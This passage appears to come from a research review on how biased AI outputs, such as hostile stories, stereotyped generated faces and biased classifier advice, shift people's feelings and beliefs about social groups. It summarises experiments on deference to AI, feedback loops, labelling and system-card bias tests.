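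The meta-analysis *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) covers attempts to use such pairings to change attitudes and behaviour in many areas of life. It pooled 505 effect sizes from 23,845 participants and found an average effect of 0.21 (Hedges's g, nearly the same as d). At this size, the average person who saw the pairings would score higher than about 58% of those who did not. The effects were larger on implicit measures than on direct questions, and immediately after the pairings than after a delay. There were some signs that positive results were more likely to be published, so the true average may be smaller.

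This evidence is useful because it concerns valence, which most experiments with AI don't measure. It suggests that mere exposure to an unpleasant portrayal would shift most people's feelings only slightly. But procedures like these are brief, and someone may use the same chatbot every day for years. Small shifts might accumulate, or people might stop noticing the portrayals.

Individual examples can also shift feelings about real groups. *(When) Do Counterattitudinal Exemplars Shift Implicit Racial Evaluations?* (Kurdi, Sanchez and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2001 study by Dasgupta and Greenwald. People who saw admired Black figures, such as Colin Powell, and despised White ones, such as the murderer Jeffrey Dahmer, showed a weaker preference for White people on the IAT afterward. A model that mostly gave its villains names from one minority might make readers feel more negatively about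 that minority.

It is less clear that such shifts last. *The robustness of implicit evaluation updating* notes that researchers have rarely demonstrated long-term change in implicit evaluations, especially from negative to positive. A single hostile story may do little harm if its effects fade within hours, but if dislike is harder to undo than to create, later pleasant portrayals might not reverse it.

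### Learning from a biased program

Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested whether people pick up the bias of a program they use. Fifty people saw each set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-recognition network trained on these judgments chose "more sad" for 65% of new sets.

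Fifty other people then judged 300 sets. After each judgment they saw the network's answer and could change their own. The researchers focused mainly on the judgments people made before seeing the network's answer to that set, so they could not have copied it. When they worked alone, people had chosen "more sad" 49.9% of the time. By the last of six blocks with the network, they chose it 61.4% of the time.

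In other versions of the experiment, the answers came from people instead of the network, or the researchers told participants the wrong source. The table shows how often participants changed their answer when the source disagreed with them, and how often their first judgment was "more sad".

| Real source | What participants believed | Changed answer after disagreement | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
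|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Network | 32.7% | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | Person | 16.8% | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | Network | 31.8% | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | Person | 11.3% | No significant change | No significant change |

Participants deferred to what they thought was a machine about twice as often as to what they thought was a person. They also absorbed more bias when the answers really came from the network, which was more biased than the people.

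In another experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. One program they worked with overstated the figure by about 25 points. People overstated it by an average of 0.6 points on their own and 2.7 points during 30 rounds with this program, so they took on about 8% of its bias. The biased program influenced them as much as an accurate one did, but they believed it had influenced them less, and people are unlikely to correct for an influence they don't notice.

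Both experiments measured perception. The first concerned the valence of facial expressions, but someone who overestimates the sadness in a set of faces does not necessarily dislike anyone. People who have to judge 12 faces in half a second also have little to rely on except the program, whereas someone with Muslim friends has much better grounds for rejecting a chatbot's contempt for Muslims.

*Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* (Allan, Azcona and colleagues, 2025) reports four experiments on 782 people that tested social judgment more directly. Participants saw photographs of young White men and women and chose traits that fitted their first impression of each person. They judged 24 faces alone, then 24 others with recommendations they believed came from an AI. Earlier raters had scored each of the 48 traits by how strongly people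 associate it with men or women, so the researchers could measure stereotyping by comparing the traits participants chose for each sex.

Recommendations that matched stereotypes increased stereotyping. Those that contradicted stereotypes reversed it but had less influence, and they worked better when GPT-3.5 wrote a description of the person than when participants saw only the recommended traits.

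In the first two experiments, the recommended traits were highlighted among the options, so participants' answers could look more or less stereotyped just because they clicked the highlighted traits. The sessions also ended without another round of unaided judgments. These experiments therefore show that people follow biased advice while they have it, but not that they believe it afterwards. They do not measure valence either, because a person can describe women as warm and men as assertive while liking both equally.

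### Looking at generated faces

People often see generated pictures without asking for advice. In a third experiment, Glickman and Sharot used Stable Diffusion to generate pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed White men. Participants repeatedly saw sets of six photographs, showing a man and a woman from each of three races, and picked the person most likely to be a financial manager. They then viewed the generated pictures, three at a time for 1.5 seconds, and repeated the task. They picked the White man 32.4% of the time before viewing the generated pictures and 38.2% afterwards. In a control group that viewed abstract patterns instead, the figure went from 28.4% to 27.3%.

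*AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization* (AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki, 2024) reports four similar studies, each with six generated pictures. In one, some participants saw six White chefs while others saw chefs of six different races, and both groups then estimated what percentage of American chefs are White. Other studies asked about the share of men in certain professions, the share of Middle Eastern men with beards and the share of Middle Eastern women who cover their heads.

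Varied pictures lowered people's estimates in all four studies, compared with seeing no pictures. Uniform pictures raised them in every study except the one on race and professions. AlDahoul and colleagues call these changes decreases and increases in bias, but a lower estimate is not necessarily fairer. If 80% of the people in a profession were White, an estimate that fell from 75% to 60% would have become less accurate. Participants also had to describe each person before giving an estimate, including the person's race or gender in the studies of professions. This drew far more attention to these features than scrolling past a picture would.

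These experiments measured people's beliefs about who does a job or how a group looks, not how much they liked anyone. AlDahoul and colleagues had pictures that could have been used to test this. When they asked the generator for a terrorist, it most often drew someone Middle Eastern and never drew a White person, and most of the criminals it drew were Black. But they showed participants pictures of chefs and accountants instead, so the effect of the most hostile pictures on viewers' feelings remains unknown.

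Alvero, Varuvel Dennison and colleagues (2026) came closest to measuring valence in *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*. They had 570 Americans assess applicants for a customer service job. Each participant saw eight profiles with ordinary photographs, retouched photographs or very attractive AI-generated faces, mixed in with 12 real candidates who were the same for everyone.

Participants who had seen the generated faces advanced 72.5% of the real candidates to an interview, while those who had seen ordinary photographs advanced 77.4%. The first group also rated the real candidates 0.15 points lower for hireability and 0.17 points lower for trustworthiness. The differences in hireability and interviews were only just statistically significant. Retouched photographs had no such effect, but the retouching was slight, so this doesn't show that the generated faces had an effect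 because they were artificial. The researchers had also picked unusually attractive generated faces, and typical ones might have less effect.

The generated faces in this case would score as favourable on a test of valence, yet they made real people look worse by comparison. This affected real candidates in general rather than one social group. Alvero and colleagues also found that generators made White faces more attractive than Black ones, by a wider margin than in photographs. The experiment does not show which candidates this difference would harm most. If viewers compare people mainly with others of the same race, flattering pictures of White people could even hurt White candidates more than Black ones.

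Image search raises the same concern. Alvero and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Guilbeault and colleagues, which found that online images amplified gender bias relative to text and influenced what viewers believed. That study also dealt more with stereotypes than with liking.

### Labels

Labelling content as AI-generated may do little to protect people from its effects. AlDahoul and colleagues told some participants that the pictures came from AI and others that an artist had made them, and found no significant difference. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that knowing that statements about gender came from AI did not broadly change how quickly people responded or how much they agreed, though it did make them more favourable to human-written statements.

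In Glickman and Sharot's experiment with faces, labelling a source as a machine had a large effect, but it made people defer to the source more, not less. The difference in tasks may explain why the two results differ. A verdict on 12 faces is worth following only if its source is competent, so beliefs about the source matter, whereas a picture of a bearded man brings bearded men to mind whoever made it. Neither result gives much reason to expect labels to prevent harm.

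### From people to models and back

Glickman and Sharot describe their results as a feedback loop, in which people pass a bias to a model and the model passes a stronger version back. They explain the strengthening by noise in the training data. Suppose 53% of the training labels are "more sad" but the labels are otherwise random, so the faces give no clue to them. A program that chooses "more sad" at random 53% of the time will match this share of the labels:

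0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.50

A program that always chooses "more sad" will match 53% of the labels, so exaggerating the bias helps it match more of them. When the researchers trained their network on such labels, it called every set more sad. When they trained it on accurate labels with the same 3-point bias, its bias stayed at 3 points.

This explanation applies less well to chatbots. A classifier gives its single most likely answer, whereas a chatbot usually picks each word at random, in proportion to its probability. If 53% of the stories it learned from were hostile to a town, roughly 53% of the stories it writes might be too. Settings or further training that make its answers less varied could bring back the exaggeration.

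The evidence from real generators is mixed. Hu and colleagues found that most language models favoured "us" over "them" about as much as the web text used to train models did. AlDahoul and colleagues compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of "a person" with a sample of faces from its training data. Men made up half of the sample but 65% of the generated people, while the share of White people fell from 63% to 47%.

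Glickman and Sharot also ran the feedback loop only once and did not train a second network on the judgments of people who had used the first. Those people ended up less biased than the network (61% against 65%), so it isn't clear whether the bias would keep growing, level off or shrink with more rounds. To test this fully for valence, researchers would need to have people read a model's stories about a group, collect the stories those people then write, and train another model on them.

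### Members of the portrayed groups

A hostile portrayal could hurt its targets even if it changed nobody else's opinion. Chien and Danks list possible harms, including stress, fear of confirming a stereotype, and conflict within a group over whether to conform to one. People may also stop considering certain options. In research they cite, girls played football worse when they believed girls were bad at it. Psychologists already have questionnaires for many of these effects, such as the Social Phobia Inventory for social anxiety.

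Most of the research behind this list is about prejudice and stereotypes in ordinary life, so it shows only what effects chatbots could have. The exposure experiments don't measure how portrayals affect the people portrayed. Allan and colleagues recruited men and women, the groups shown in the pictures, but measured their impressions of other people. Researchers could study this effect by asking disabled people to read a model's stories about disabled characters, then measuring their distress and whether they want to use the model again.

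Some effects may be too small to detect in individuals. Chien and Danks point out that a slight fall in each person's likelihood of applying for a job may matter little to that person but a great deal to the group. If 100,000 women each became half a percentage point less likely to apply, employers would receive 500 fewer applications. Questioning users after every conversation to find such effects would annoy them, and those who answered might not be typical. Chien and Danks suggest watching for changes in behaviour instead, but treating them only as indirect evidence of what people think and feel.

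### What developers report

Developers describe their tests of new models in reports called system cards. In 2025, Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's card for GPT-5 included scores on BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes. A typical BBQ question describes two people from different groups and asks which of them did something, often without providing enough information to tell. In those cases, a model shows bias if it picks the person who fits the stereotype instead of answering that it can't tell.

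Many BBQ questions ask about something discreditable, so valence can affect the answers. But each question is built around a particular stereotype, and the model has only three answers to choose from. A high score shows that a model avoids guessing from stereotypes on these questions, but it doesn't measure how warmly the model writes about the same groups. Claude Opus 4.6 does almost perfectly on BBQ but still produced harmful associations in *StereoTales*. To test valence, a developer could have a model write several hundred stories about each group from prompts that differ only in the group named, then score the stories for regard and publish the differences.

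Even that would measure only what the model produces. None of these exposure experiments followed people who were using a chatbot or image generator for their own purposes, and most lasted a single session, so they can't show whether months of ordinary use change how anyone feels about a group. The companies that run these models are in the best position to find out, because they could survey willing users about their attitudes at intervals and compare the answers with what the model had produced for them.
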